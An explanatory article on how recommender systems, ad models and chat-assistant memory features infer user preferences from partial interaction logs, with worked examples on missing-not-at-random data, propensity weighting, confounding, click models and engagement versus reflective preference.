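# How well personalisation models infer user preferences from partial observation

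## What a personalisation model sees and what it tries to infer

A personalisation model is a statistical model that adjusts what a service does for each user. Recommender systems choose which books, songs or videos a person sees first, and ad-delivery models choose which advertisements they see. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude carry facts about a person from one conversation to the next and fit their answers to those facts. All of them learn from an interaction log, which is the service provider's record of what it showed a user and what the user did, including clicks, purchases, ratings and messages.

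A personalisation model has to infer what a person wants from a log that is never complete. The provider observes some of what the person does and very little of why they do it, which is called partial observation. A better model would fix only some of the resulting mistakes.

### One user, three services

Take an invented user, Joan, who has accounts with an online bookshop, a short-video feed and a chat assistant.

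A bookshop logs a customer's searches, the pages she opens, her purchases and her star ratings. In December she buys a pastry chef's memoir for her brother. He tells her he loves it, so she gives it four stars on his behalf. The shop has no record that the book was a gift, or of the detective novels she borrows from the public library, which make up most of her reading. She would also like Norwegian poetry very much, but the shop has never shown her any.

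A video feed logs how many seconds of each clip a user watches, and what she likes, skips or shares. One night she watches eleven clips about back pain to the end because her back hurts and she is worried about it. The feed logs eleven completed views but not her worry. It also doesn't log her favourite videos, long films about woodworking, because she watches those on the television through her husband's account with another company.

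Joan tells the chat assistant more, because people tend to explain themselves when they ask for help. She has told it that she is vegetarian, asked for a running plan, and asked for a lamb recipe because a friend was coming to dinner. This provider therefore has some of her reasons as well as her actions, but only those she typed, which don't include what her physiotherapist told her about running.

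### Three gaps in the record

Joan has never clicked on Norwegian poetry because the shop has never shown it to her. She has had no exposure to it, meaning no chance to respond, so her lack of clicks is not evidence about her preferences. If the shop had shown her a poetry collection and she had scrolled past, that would be weak evidence of indifference. A provider that stores only clicks, and not what was on the screen, cannot tell the two cases apart.

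The memoir is a different kind of problem, because the shop logged Joan's action correctly and the action still does not reveal what she likes to read. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google's announcement of a feature that connects its assistant to a user's other Google apps, gives another example. Hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. More photos would not help, because each one fits both explanations, but the user can resolve the ambiguity by telling Gemini "I don't like golf".

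The library loans and the woodworking films are off-service behaviour, things a user does where the provider cannot see them. The evidence exists and may be perfectly clear, but either somebody else holds it or nobody does.

These problems need different fixes. A shop can close an exposure gap by occasionally showing customers unfamiliar books, and it can resolve an ambiguous purchase by asking the customer about it. To learn about behaviour outside its own service, it needs a link to records kept elsewhere, usually by another company. Any newly linked source can add ambiguity, even one from the same company, as with the golf photos that reach Gemini through a link to Google's own Photos app.

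Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, gave the common limit a mathematical form. Write S for the user's actual state (goals, constraints, tastes), H for everything the system has observed about the user, and A for the action it takes. The action can depend on the user only by way of the observed history, so the three form a chain, S → H → A. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

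I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose Joan buys half her books for herself and half as gifts, and the log looks identical in both cases. Whether a given purchase reflects her own taste is then one bit of information, and H contains none of it. No model can beat a coin toss. General knowledge helps only where the log gives it something to work on: a model might learn that December purchases are often gifts, but then the date is part of H. If the shop adds a "this is a gift" box and Joan ticks it honestly, the whole bit becomes available.

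The inequality gives only an upper bound. A model may fall far below it, and an action can vary with the user's state without helping the user. Talebirad and colleagues point out that showing that missing observations limit a particular system requires running the same system with more and with fewer observations and comparing the results.

### How the models turn records into predictions

**Ratings.** The classic method is matrix factorisation. Picture a table with a row for every customer, a column for every book and a rating in the few cells that customers have filled in. The method assigns each customer and each book a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Say there are two numbers per vector and the average rating is 3. Then

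predicted rating = 3 + (user's first number × book's first number) + (user's second number × book's second number).

Nobody labels these numbers in advance, but suppose the first turns out to track crime and the second food, and that other customers' ratings have already determined the books' vectors. Joan has given five stars to a mystery set in a bakery, with vector (2, 1), and four to the pastry chef's memoir, which includes a murder trial and has vector (1, 2). If her own numbers are x and y, subtracting three from each rating gives 2x + y = 2 and x + 2y = 1. The solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which the model can use to score books she has never opened.

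But Joan's brother gave the memoir its four stars. Joan would have given it one, which changes the second equation to x + 2y = −2 and her vector to (2, −2).

| Book | Book's vector | Prediction from the log | Prediction from Joan's own taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery set in a bakery | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Pastry chef's memoir | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Police thriller | (1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| Bread-baking manual | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |

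Because of one gift, the model's predicted rating is one star too low for the thriller and two stars too high for the bread manual. The model still reproduces both logged ratings exactly, so the shop's own data would not reveal the error.

Real systems use many more numbers per vector and fit the user and item vectors together. They minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large numbers, which prevents two ratings from moving a vector as far as they do here. The sum includes errors only from the filled cells, which is a source of bias if the empty cells differ systematically from the filled ones.

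Most people rate very little, so services rely on clicks, purchases and viewing time. A click log records only what people clicked, so a model trained on clicks alone could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everybody clicks on everything. It also needs examples of things people did not want. One method counts every item a user did not click as a zero but gives it little weight, and gives more weight to items the user returned to repeatedly. Another takes pairs of items, one that the user clicked and one that she did not, and adjusts the vectors until the clicked item scores higher. Both methods treat the Norwegian poetry as something Joan passed over, though she may never have seen it, unless the provider also uses its records of what she was shown. Many newer systems take a user's recent actions in order and predict the next one, so after someone watches eleven clips about back pain,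 they will very likely rank another near the top.

**Comparisons.** A chat assistant has no fixed catalogue to score. Its provider can instead display two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A personalised model can score an answer by taking the dot product of a user vector and a vector of the answer's features. Suppose Joan's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. An answer that is brief but not warm scores 1.5, one that is warm but not brief scores 0.5, and a logistic function of the difference gives a 73% chance that she picks the brief one. Training estimates her weights from her picks. A system can learn the feature dimensions from many people's comparisons, then estimate a new user's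 weights from a handful of her own, though trials are needed to measure how much real users gain from this.

A comparison provides little evidence about a user's preferences. Each pick carries at most one bit of information, and the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If Joan finds both answers useless and picks the less bad one, her pick looks the same as a choice between two excellent answers.

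The memory features of the main chat assistants work mostly with ordinary sentences. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's input as I = S + M + q, where the system prompt S (the provider's standing instructions), a list of memories M and the user's question q are joined end to end. A memory might read "User has diabetes" or "User's trip is in May". The underlying model is the same for everyone, but the input text changes. Users can read and correct a profile of this kind, which is a clear advantage over a vector.

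According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT at first saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on many past chats at once, and in June 2026 the company began to release a more capable version. The process updates memories as time passes, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, in August, a note that they went. OpenAI distinguishes instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, which the user never states. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco presumably wants local suggestions, even if they haven't asked for them.

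When every memory is in the prompt, some will affect answers to which they are irrelevant. This is called over-personalisation. Filtering the memories can reduce it, but can also stop models from using relevant ones. Hannoon and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only those memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. Averaged over the models they tested, the share of answers with improper leakage from one area of life to another fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. The starting leakage rate is weak evidence about everyday use, because the test cases were designed to provoke leakage and a language model judged the answers, but the trade-off is still informative. Sorting the memories under headings such as health and schedule, without removing any, did better on balance. The best version cut leakage by 8.8 percentage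 points on average and slightly improved the use of relevant memories.

### What chat assistants can draw on in late 2026

The bookshop and the video feed each collect data only from their own service. Chat assistants now draw on data from beyond their own service, to varying extents. The table is based on three help pages as they stood in October and November 2026: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

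| Assistant | Records it can use | Records that stay out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library, connected apps such as Gmail | Temporary chats, unless the user saves them; apps the user has not connected |
| Gemini (Google) | Past chats; Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Workspace apps; Search, Maps and Shopping; Contacts; Wallet; Photos; YouTube | The Timeline in Maps; apps the user has not connected |
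| Claude (Anthropic) | Memories saved from chats and from tasks run in the cloud; on paid plans, a search of past chats | Incognito chats; by default, sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics; chats that used linked financial accounts |

The data an assistant can use depends on the user's plan, region and settings. In March 2026, for example, Google let Gemini personalise from Web & App Activity and YouTube History only if users kept those settings on. Two people with the same subscription can therefore give the same model very different histories.

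Gemini nominally has the widest reach of the three. Google uses photos to infer a user's interests, relationships and past whereabouts, partly by matching the user's face with locations and times. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reported more than 50 app integrations across Gemini and Search. That figure probably overstates how much evidence about preferences they add, since some integrations exist to carry out tasks, such as booking a table through OpenTable.

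Anthropic makes the opposite choice by keeping sensitive topics out of Claude's memory by default. If Joan tells Claude about her back, Claude may not account for it in next month's running plan unless she mentions it again or Claude searches the old chat. She can change the setting so that Claude remembers sensitive topics, but she would give up some privacy.

Users can also move memories from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, and the user pastes the reply into Claude. The feature is experimental, and Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar feature that also accepts complete chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude. In April 2026 it was not available in the European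 Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A complete history is better evidence than a list of memories, because the list repeats the first assistant's errors and omissions.

None of this covers Joan's library loans, her husband's television account or the conversation with her physiotherapist, unless she mentions them or a connected app has some record of them. She also cannot fully check what an assistant has used. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave details out, and that the sources listed under a response may not include every factor that shaped it.

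### Three meanings of inferring well

People who say that a model "knows what users want" may mean any of three things, and one can easily be true without the others. They may mean that the model predicts what a user will do next. They may mean that it recovers her preferences, meaning that it ranks options as she would rank them for herself, including options she has never been shown. Or they may mean that it leaves her better off by her own judgement.

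On the night of the eleven clips, the feed's model predicts a 95% chance that Joan will watch a twelfth clip about back pain to the end, and she does. If it is also right about nineteen of the next twenty clips, it predicts her actions almost perfectly. Yet Joan would rather watch a woodworking film than any of those clips, and the feed has never offered her one, so the model is wrong about what she likes most. By morning she has slept badly, feels more frightened than before and wishes she had stopped after the first clip. A viewer who loved medical videos and went to bed happy would have left the same log.

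A system can infer a user's preferences correctly and still fail to benefit her. The bookshop could correctly work out that Joan loves detective novels, then send her a discount every evening until she has spent more than she meant to. Her explicit approval would not guarantee that she benefited either. In their model, Talebirad and colleagues separate R, the user's immediate evaluation of an action through ratings, acceptance or corrections, from U, her reflective assessment, at a specified later time, of whether the action benefited her. The system receives R as it goes along, but usually not U, because the consequences have yet to arrive. A system that optimises R as a stand-in for U can raise R without raising U.

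The three claims also need different evidence. A provider can check predicted actions against its existing log by hiding the latest entries and having the model predict them. To check a preference, someone has to offer Joan the woodworking film and the back-pain clip side by side, or ask her which she would rather have. To find out whether she is better off, someone has to ask her again later, and decide beforehand whether "later" means the next morning or the next year.

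## What missing records can hide

To infer a user's preferences, a film service has to estimate how he would rate films he hasn't rated. Statisticians imagine a complete table of the rating every user would give every film if he watched it. A second table uses ones and zeros to mark which of these ratings the service has observed. A third gives each rating's propensity, which is the probability that the service observes it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares the problem to a medical study, in which doctors see how a patient did on the drug she took but not how she would have done on the others.

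If every rating in the table were equally likely to be observed, the observed ratings would be a fair sample. They rarely are, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, and services mostly show films they expect people to like. The ratings are then missing not at random, meaning that the chance a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. A naive model averages over the observed ratings without correcting for this.

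### An example with ten films

Ben, another invented user, would give five stars to each of five action films and three stars to each of five dramas. His true average is 4.0. He watches and rates each action film with probability 0.8 and each drama with probability 0.2, so the service can expect about four action ratings and one drama rating. The naive average is

(4 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 4.6.

Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each observed rating by one over its propensity. An action rating then counts for 1/0.8 = 1.25 films and a drama rating for 1/0.2 = 5 films:

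(4 × 5 × 1.25 + 1 × 3 × 5) / 10 = 4.0.

The one drama that Ben rated stands in for the four that he didn't.

The bias that causes an error of 0.6 stars can also make a provider choose the wrong model. Suppose model A predicts five stars for every film, while model B predicts 4.4 for the action films and 3 for the dramas.

| Model | Error per action film | Error per drama | Average error on all ten films | Average error on the ratings observed |
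|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

B is more than three times as accurate, but A looks better on the observed ratings because its errors are on dramas, which Ben seldom rates. Schnabel and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation based on real film ratings. A model that mistook some one-star films for five-star films had a true average error of 0.102 stars, but the naive estimate was 0.011. A model that made the same number of mistakes on four-star films had a true error of 0.026, but the naive estimate was 0.173. Weighting corrected both estimates. The same weights can be used in training. A weighted version of matrix factorisation divides each squared error by its propensity before adding them up.

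The correction is right on average, but a single user's estimate can be far off. If Ben rates four action films and no dramas, the weighted estimate is 2.5. If he also rates two dramas, it is 5.5, which is higher than any rating he could give. The estimate's standard deviation is about 1.45 stars for one user, but only about 0.015 for the average of 10,000 independent users like him. If the dramas had a propensity of 0.02, the standard deviation for one user would be about 4.7 stars. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten keeps every estimate on the scale but introduces a small bias.

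### Where weighting fails

Weighting works only if every propensity is above zero. If the service never shows Ben a drama and he rates all five action films, no weighting of those ratings can provide evidence about his taste in dramas. Joan's bookshop has the same problem with Norwegian poetry.

The service can still put limits on Ben's average rating, because ratings run from one to five. Molinari (2020) sets out bounds derived by Charles Manski in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of what economists can learn from incomplete data. The lower bound counts every missing rating as a one, and the upper bound counts it as a five. Half of Ben's ratings are fives and half are missing, so his average lies between 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. In the original example, where the service observes about half the ratings and they average 4.6, the bounds are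 about 2.8 and 4.8.

Data from more users like Ben would not narrow those intervals. Molinari stresses the difference between sampling error, which shrinks as a dataset grows, and a failure of identification, which doesn't. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Ben's average becomes identifiable if the service assumes that his missing ratings resemble his observed ones. The service then estimates the average as 4.6, which is wrong, and it could not use the log to refute the assumption.

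The propensities also have to be right. A provider knows them if it picks which ads to show at random, using probabilities it set itself, but it has to estimate them when users choose for themselves. If the service estimates 0.4 for the dramas instead of 0.2, the weighted average comes to 3.25, which is further from the truth than the naive 4.6. Underestimates can cause even larger errors, since an estimate of 0.05 gives an average of 8.5.

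Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, estimated propensities by assuming that the propensity table has a low nuclear norm, which roughly means that a few shared patterns account for most of it. Other researchers train a classifier to predict which cells are filled. Kweon and Yu (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, point out that such classifiers tend to be overconfident and often produce propensities that are much too low. If a classifier were well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 cells to which it gave a propensity of 0.2 would be filled. Many systems also put a floor under the propensities, which limits the largest weights but brings back some of the bias. For Ben, a floor of 0.4 gives 3.25, the same as the wrong estimate.

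A doubly robust estimator adds a second line of defence. It guesses every rating, including the missing ones, and then uses the observed ratings to correct the guesses:

estimate for one film = guess + (observed rating − guess) / propensity,

where the correction applies only if the service has observed the rating. The estimate is right on average if either the guesses or the propensities are right. The table assumes that the service has the correct figures for the action films.

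| Guess for each drama | Propensity used for dramas | Ben's average, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 4.0 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | 4.0 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 4.25 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 2.5 |

When the guess and the propensity are both wrong, the bias for each film is the error in the guess multiplied by the relative error in the propensity, so two moderate errors produce a small bias, as in the third row. But a propensity that is far too low can make the result much worse than using the guess alone, which would have given 4.5. Kweon and Yu also show that the variance grows with one over the square of the estimated propensity, so they calibrate both the guess and the propensity before combining them.

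### Hidden causes of watching and liking

Weighting worked for Ben because, within a genre, nothing that affected his rating also affected whether he watched the film. Suppose instead that he is in a reflective mood a third of the time, and would give a drama five stars in that mood but two stars otherwise. His average for dramas is still 3. He watches and rates a given drama with probability 0.5 when he is in the mood and 0.05 when he isn't, so the overall propensity is still 0.2, but his observed drama ratings average 4.5. The naive average over all films is about 4.9, and weighting with the correct overall propensity only lowers it to 4.75. The true average is 4.0, which the service could recover if it knew his mood each time.

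Mood is a confounder here, meaning it affects both what Ben watches and how much he likes it. In *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021) distinguish confounding from exposure bias, in which some items are shown more than others. They give the weather as another example. Rain may make one person want a games console, while someone who avoids the sun for medical reasons may want the console more on bright days. Providers can measure the weather but seldom log anyone's mood, and no test can show that they have measured every confounder.

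Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, looked for traces of hidden causes in the viewing record itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model to the table of who watched what, ignoring the ratings.
2. Use it to calculate how likely each user was to watch each film.
3. Add that figure to the rating model as an extra term, as a substitute for the confounders that nobody measured.

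The deconfounded model is based on the idea that a cause affecting many of a person's viewing choices should leave correlations among them. For example, a user mostly watches westerns but has also seen and liked two Korean dramas, in an area where foreign films are hard to find. An ordinary model gives the two dramas little weight among so many westerns. The deconfounded model gives them more because she liked both and probably had few chances to see others.

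A cause that affects only one film leaves no correlations among choices, so the method would miss it. Researchers also disagree about when such correlations are enough to identify the effects of hidden causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge published examples where the correlations are not enough, and reply that their theorem rests on different assumptions.

Xu, Tan and colleagues used another method, called front-door adjustment. They assume that an item affects a user's reaction only through its fixed features, such as a laptop's brand, colour and memory, and that hidden causes like mood don't change those features. The method identifies each item's features, then estimates how people respond to those features across many items. Sales rank can't be one of these features because users' behaviour determines it. The assumption is plausible for a laptop's memory, but it fails if people also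 like an item because a friend recommended it. Both methods predicted preferences better than competing methods in their designers' own tests, but a service would have to judge whether the assumptions hold for its users.

### What a click reveals

With clicks, the provider doesn't even know which observations are missing, as with the poetry that Joan never clicked on. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, used a simple click model, in which a user clicks on an item if she has been exposed to it and it is relevant to her:

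P(click) = P(exposure) × P(relevance).

Suppose 10% of a shop's users click on a poetry collection. Perhaps 20% of users saw it and half of those were interested (0.2 × 0.5), or half saw it and 20% of those were interested (0.5 × 0.2). In the first case the shop should show the collection to many more people, and in the second it probably shouldn't. With a billion more clicks, the shop could estimate the 10% very precisely but still couldn't tell which case it is in.

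Saito and colleagues proved that counting unclicked items as low-weight zeros is unbiased in general only if every user has been exposed to every item. Another method estimates exposure and gives more weight to items that users probably saw, but it reveals little about obscure items because hardly anyone has seen them. A provider that knows the probability of exposure can divide the click rate by it. For example, a 10% click rate with 20% exposure implies 50% relevance. Like other uses of propensity weighting, this is unreliable when the probabilities are small.

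Providers can log what they put on each screen, which helps a great deal, but people don't look at everything on it. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example that looks as if it should be easy, in which a service displays four items in two different orders and knows every click probability exactly.

| Position | First order | Clicks | Second order | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
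| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

If everyone looks at position 1, A is relevant to 90% of users and B to 80%. B gets only 64% in position 2, so 80% of users look there, which is consistent with A's 72%. The figures for the lower positions show that C is relevant to twice as many people as D, but not to how many. If 40% of users look at position 3, everyone who sees C wants it, which makes it the best of the four items. If 80% look there, only half of them want C, which makes it worse than A and B.

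The problem is that no item appeared in both the top half and the bottom half. Showing C once in position 2 would fix this. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) gives the general requirement. If display conditions are linked whenever they share an item, the resulting graph must be connected. The paper also found that large real datasets can fail this requirement.

Even with a connected graph, the click model must be right to multiply exposure by relevance. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* that this tacitly assumes that, among users who look the same to the model, those who see an item are no more likely to want it than those who don't. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking users love poetry and would click on the poetry collection 80% of the time, while the other half never would. If the shop shows it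 to 40% of the poetry lovers and nobody else, exposure is 20% and the click rate is 16%. Dividing gives a relevance of 80%, but the true figure for the group is 40%. The same people could therefore appear to have different tastes under two recommenders. The paper trains the model against the worst exposure pattern that is still reasonably close to an estimated one, which protects against errors but does not identify the true pattern.

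### Options the person never considered

Economists faced a version of this problem before recommender systems existed. They usually infer preferences from choices by assuming that a person picks the best of the available options, but the analyst often doesn't know which options that person considered. If Joan buys a police thriller, she may have compared it with every other crime novel in the shop and liked it best. She may also have looked only at that book and bought it, in which case, as Molinari points out, the choice gives no information about her preferences.

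The analyst can still learn something from the minimum number of options she considered. If she considered at least *k* of *n* options, she prefers her choice to at least *k* − 1 others, so it ranks no lower than *n* − *k* + 1. With three options and at least two considered, her choice is her favourite or second favourite. With 10,000 books and at least 20 considered, the analyst can conclude only that the thriller is among her top 9,981.

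Changing the set of options can be more informative. Suppose 10% of visitors buy a thriller when a cookbook is also on the page, but only 6% buy it once the shop removes the cookbook. Matias Cattaneo and colleagues, whose result Molinari reviews, assume that removing an item never makes people less likely to consider any particular selection of the remaining items. Under that assumption, the drop can't come from visitors who never considered the cookbook, so some visitors must have considered both books and picked the thriller, which means they prefer it. The argument also assumes that all visitors share one ranking, so it suits personalisation poorly unless a provider can watch the same person choose many times.

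### Purchases made elsewhere

Suppose the bookshop sells a reader two crime novels a month. She may buy no other books, or she may also buy eight history books a month from another shop. In both cases, the bookshop's log shows a light buyer who reads only crime.

Marketing researchers call a customer's total spending in a category the size of the customer's wallet, and a seller's portion of that spending its share of wallet. In an example from *Researchers' model helps predict consumer spending* (2015), someone spends $100 a month on fiction, $80 of it at Amazon and $20 at Barnes & Noble, so Amazon's share is 80%. *Predicting customer wallet without survey data* notes that a company generally can't observe either the total or its own share.

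Off-service behaviour adds a third factor to the click model:

P(purchase here) = P(exposure) × P(wants it) × P(buys it here, if she wants it).

Even if the shop is certain that the reader saw a history of Rome, a 10% chance of purchase could mean that she wants one history book in ten and always buys here, or that she wants half of them and buys a fifth of those here. A good exposure log can make matters worse. If it shows that she has seen dozens of history books and bought none, the shop's model predicts with high confidence that she dislikes history, even though she may be buying history books elsewhere.

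The timing of recorded purchases sometimes reveals missing ones. Kellogg Insight's *Peeking Inside the Wallet* describes a model by the marketing researchers Chen and Steckel, which estimated that 350 cardholders used the cards under study for about one in five of their grocery purchases. Most households shop for food at fairly regular intervals. If someone shops every seven days and uses the card now and then, the gaps in the card record will be 7, 21 or 35 days, which suggests there were other trips in between. But this depends on regularity. If a customer buys at completely random moments, ten purchases a month with a fifth on the card produce the same pattern of dates as two purchases a month, all on the card. Book buying is probably closer to random than grocery shopping is.

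A provider may need outside data to fill gaps in its own records. In *Size and Share of Customer Wallet*, Du, Kamakura and Mela (2007) developed a way to add information about customers' dealings with competitors to a firm's own records. In *Personalization From Incomplete Data*, Padmanabhan (2001) found that models trained on 20,000 users' browsing across many websites predicted purchases better than models trained only on the data available to a single site.

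A provider can also mistake one customer for two when that person uses a phone and a desktop computer without logging in. Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, give an example with two customers who each make one purchase on a desktop. One has seen two ads and the other four, so the extra ads had no effect. However, the analyst sees four customers, because each person's two devices are recorded separately.

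| Record | Purchases | Ads, if people mostly see them on the desktop | Ads, if people mostly see them on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1, desktop | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer 1, phone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Customer 2, desktop | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Customer 2, phone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated effect of one more ad | | +0.4 purchases | −0.4 purchases |

A model trained on the first version would estimate that these customers respond well to ads, while a model trained on the second would estimate that they respond badly. Lin and Misra proved that analysts can't determine the direction of this bias or bound its size without further assumptions. More data doesn't remove the bias, and linking only some of the split records can make it harder to correct. But if an experiment shows ads with equal probability on every device, the estimate is too small by a factor equal to the number of fragments per person,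 so analysts can correct it by multiplying by that number. They can also compare groups of similar people instead of individuals, which removes the bias but gives less precise estimates.

### The ceiling on what a system can infer

Talebirad and colleagues' inequality, I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H), covers all these cases at once. A system's action A can carry no more information about the user's state S than the observed history H does. The proof is short. The information that H and A jointly carry about S can be split in two ways:

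I(S; H) + I(S; A | H) = I(S; A) + I(S; H | A).

The second term on the left is the information the action adds for someone who already knows the history. It is zero because the system chose the action using only that history. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(S; A) can't exceed I(S; H).

Suppose half of the bookshop's crime readers also love history, but only one in ten of those has ever bought a history book from this shop, and those who don't love history never have. Knowing whether a given crime reader loves history takes one bit of information, and the purchase log provides about 0.05 bits on average. The best possible guesses from this log would be right 55% of the time, so a larger model trained on the same log could not do better.

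Talebirad and colleagues include both the user's requests and the system's observations in the history. Any memory or summary the system derives from these is a function of that history. When a chat assistant rewrites its notes about a user, it may therefore make the information easier to use, but it can't add any and may lose some.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that more observation will help. A new data source can raise that bound by adding information irrelevant to the task, and old observations become less useful as people change.

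An action can also reveal a customer's preferences without being useful to her. If the shop sent every history lover an advertisement for a book she had bought elsewhere the week before, and sent nothing to anyone else, its actions would perfectly reveal which customers love history but would not help them. A single yes-or-no fact can matter more than everything else in a person's history, such as whether someone asking for a recipe is allergic to nuts.

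### How today's inference shapes tomorrow's data

So far the propensities have been fixed, but in a working service the model largely determines them. It ranks the items, users respond to what they see, and the provider trains the next model on their responses.

This loop corrects some errors and preserves others. If the bookshop overestimates how much Joan likes cookery, it shows her cookbooks, she ignores them and the estimate falls. If it underestimates how much she would like Norwegian poetry, it never shows her any, so it never tests the estimate. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be underestimates.

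The mathematical model in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui, 2020) divides the catalogue into groups of similar items and defines a user's blind spot as the relevant groups she has never seen. It assumes that she discovers items only through the recommender, that she gives feedback on everything she sees, and that the recommender always ranks groups closer to what she has already seen above groups further away. Under these assumptions, once she has seen more groups than fit into one round of recommendations, the expected number of new groups in the next round is zero. She may keep getting new items from a group she has already seen, such as crime novels, but her blind spot stops shrinking.

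The conclusion follows closely from the assumptions, since a recommender that always ranks familiar items first will stop showing unfamiliar ones. People also hear about books from friends, and many services explore by showing some items that the model doesn't favour. Exploration also raises propensities above zero, which weighting requires, but it can take many recommendations. If a shop gives one recommendation slot in a hundred to a book drawn at random from 10,000, a book that the model never picks has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given slot, so its weight would be a million. Exploring by genre takes far fewer recommendations, but it assumes that a reader who likes one poetry collection will like others, which may be wrong.

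Users of chat assistants control some of the data the assistant receives. Talebirad and colleagues describe how a user can decide to connect a calendar or share her health data after getting useful answers, and can disconnect them after a bad mistake. The missing data therefore depends partly on how well the assistant has performed. An assistant that serves some users badly may end up with the least data about them, which would make it harder to improve.

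Recommendations may also change the tastes that the model is trying to infer. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) modelled a user whose tastes drift slightly towards what she is shown. If the system predicts that she will like a certain kind of video 73.1% of the time, their formula puts the true figure at about 75.4% for a mildly impressionable user. The system receives more positive feedback than it predicted, so it raises its estimate and shows her more of these videos, which shifts her taste again. They proved that, if the items vary enough in their features, this process never settles into a stable state. The only equilibrium is a user with no preferences, and the slightest preference moves the system away from it.

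Their model assumes the drift, so the theorem can't show how much real people change. But if they do change, no weighting scheme can solve the resulting problem, because a user's taste then depends partly on what the service has already shown her. In Ben's table, every film had a fixed rating that the service only had to uncover.

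## When behaviour does not settle what someone prefers

Even if Joan's video service had a record of everything she watches, skips or never sees, on any device and with any company, it could still misjudge what she wants, because people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

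### One person with two sets of preferences

Their model divides a user into two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. These are her reflective preferences, meaning what she would endorse on consideration. A session on Joan's video feed goes like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the feed, weighing what she will enjoy against the time she will waste.
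2. While she is interested, each clip is worth v to her on average and costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each clip, her interest continues with probability q and otherwise ends for the night.
3. Once her interest has ended, further clips are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when a clip fails to hook system 1. Each clip hooks it with probability p, and then she watches another.

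On average, Joan watches 1/(1 − q) clips while she is interested and another p/(1 − p) afterwards, so

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) clips,

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She doesn't open the feed if the net benefit would be negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness and q its span. Suppose v = 4 and W = 1, and the service tries two changes to its mix of clips.

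| Mix of clips | q | p | Average session | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 clips | 5 |
| Clips that interest her for longer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 clips | 14 |
| Clips that are harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 clips | 2 |

Both changes double her engagement, but one nearly triples her benefit and the other cuts it by more than half. The whole distribution of session lengths is the same in both cases, so the service could not tell from any amount of session data which change it had made. If the service kept raising p, it would see engagement climb steadily until sessions averaged eight clips, at which point her net benefit would be zero. With any further increase, she would quit.

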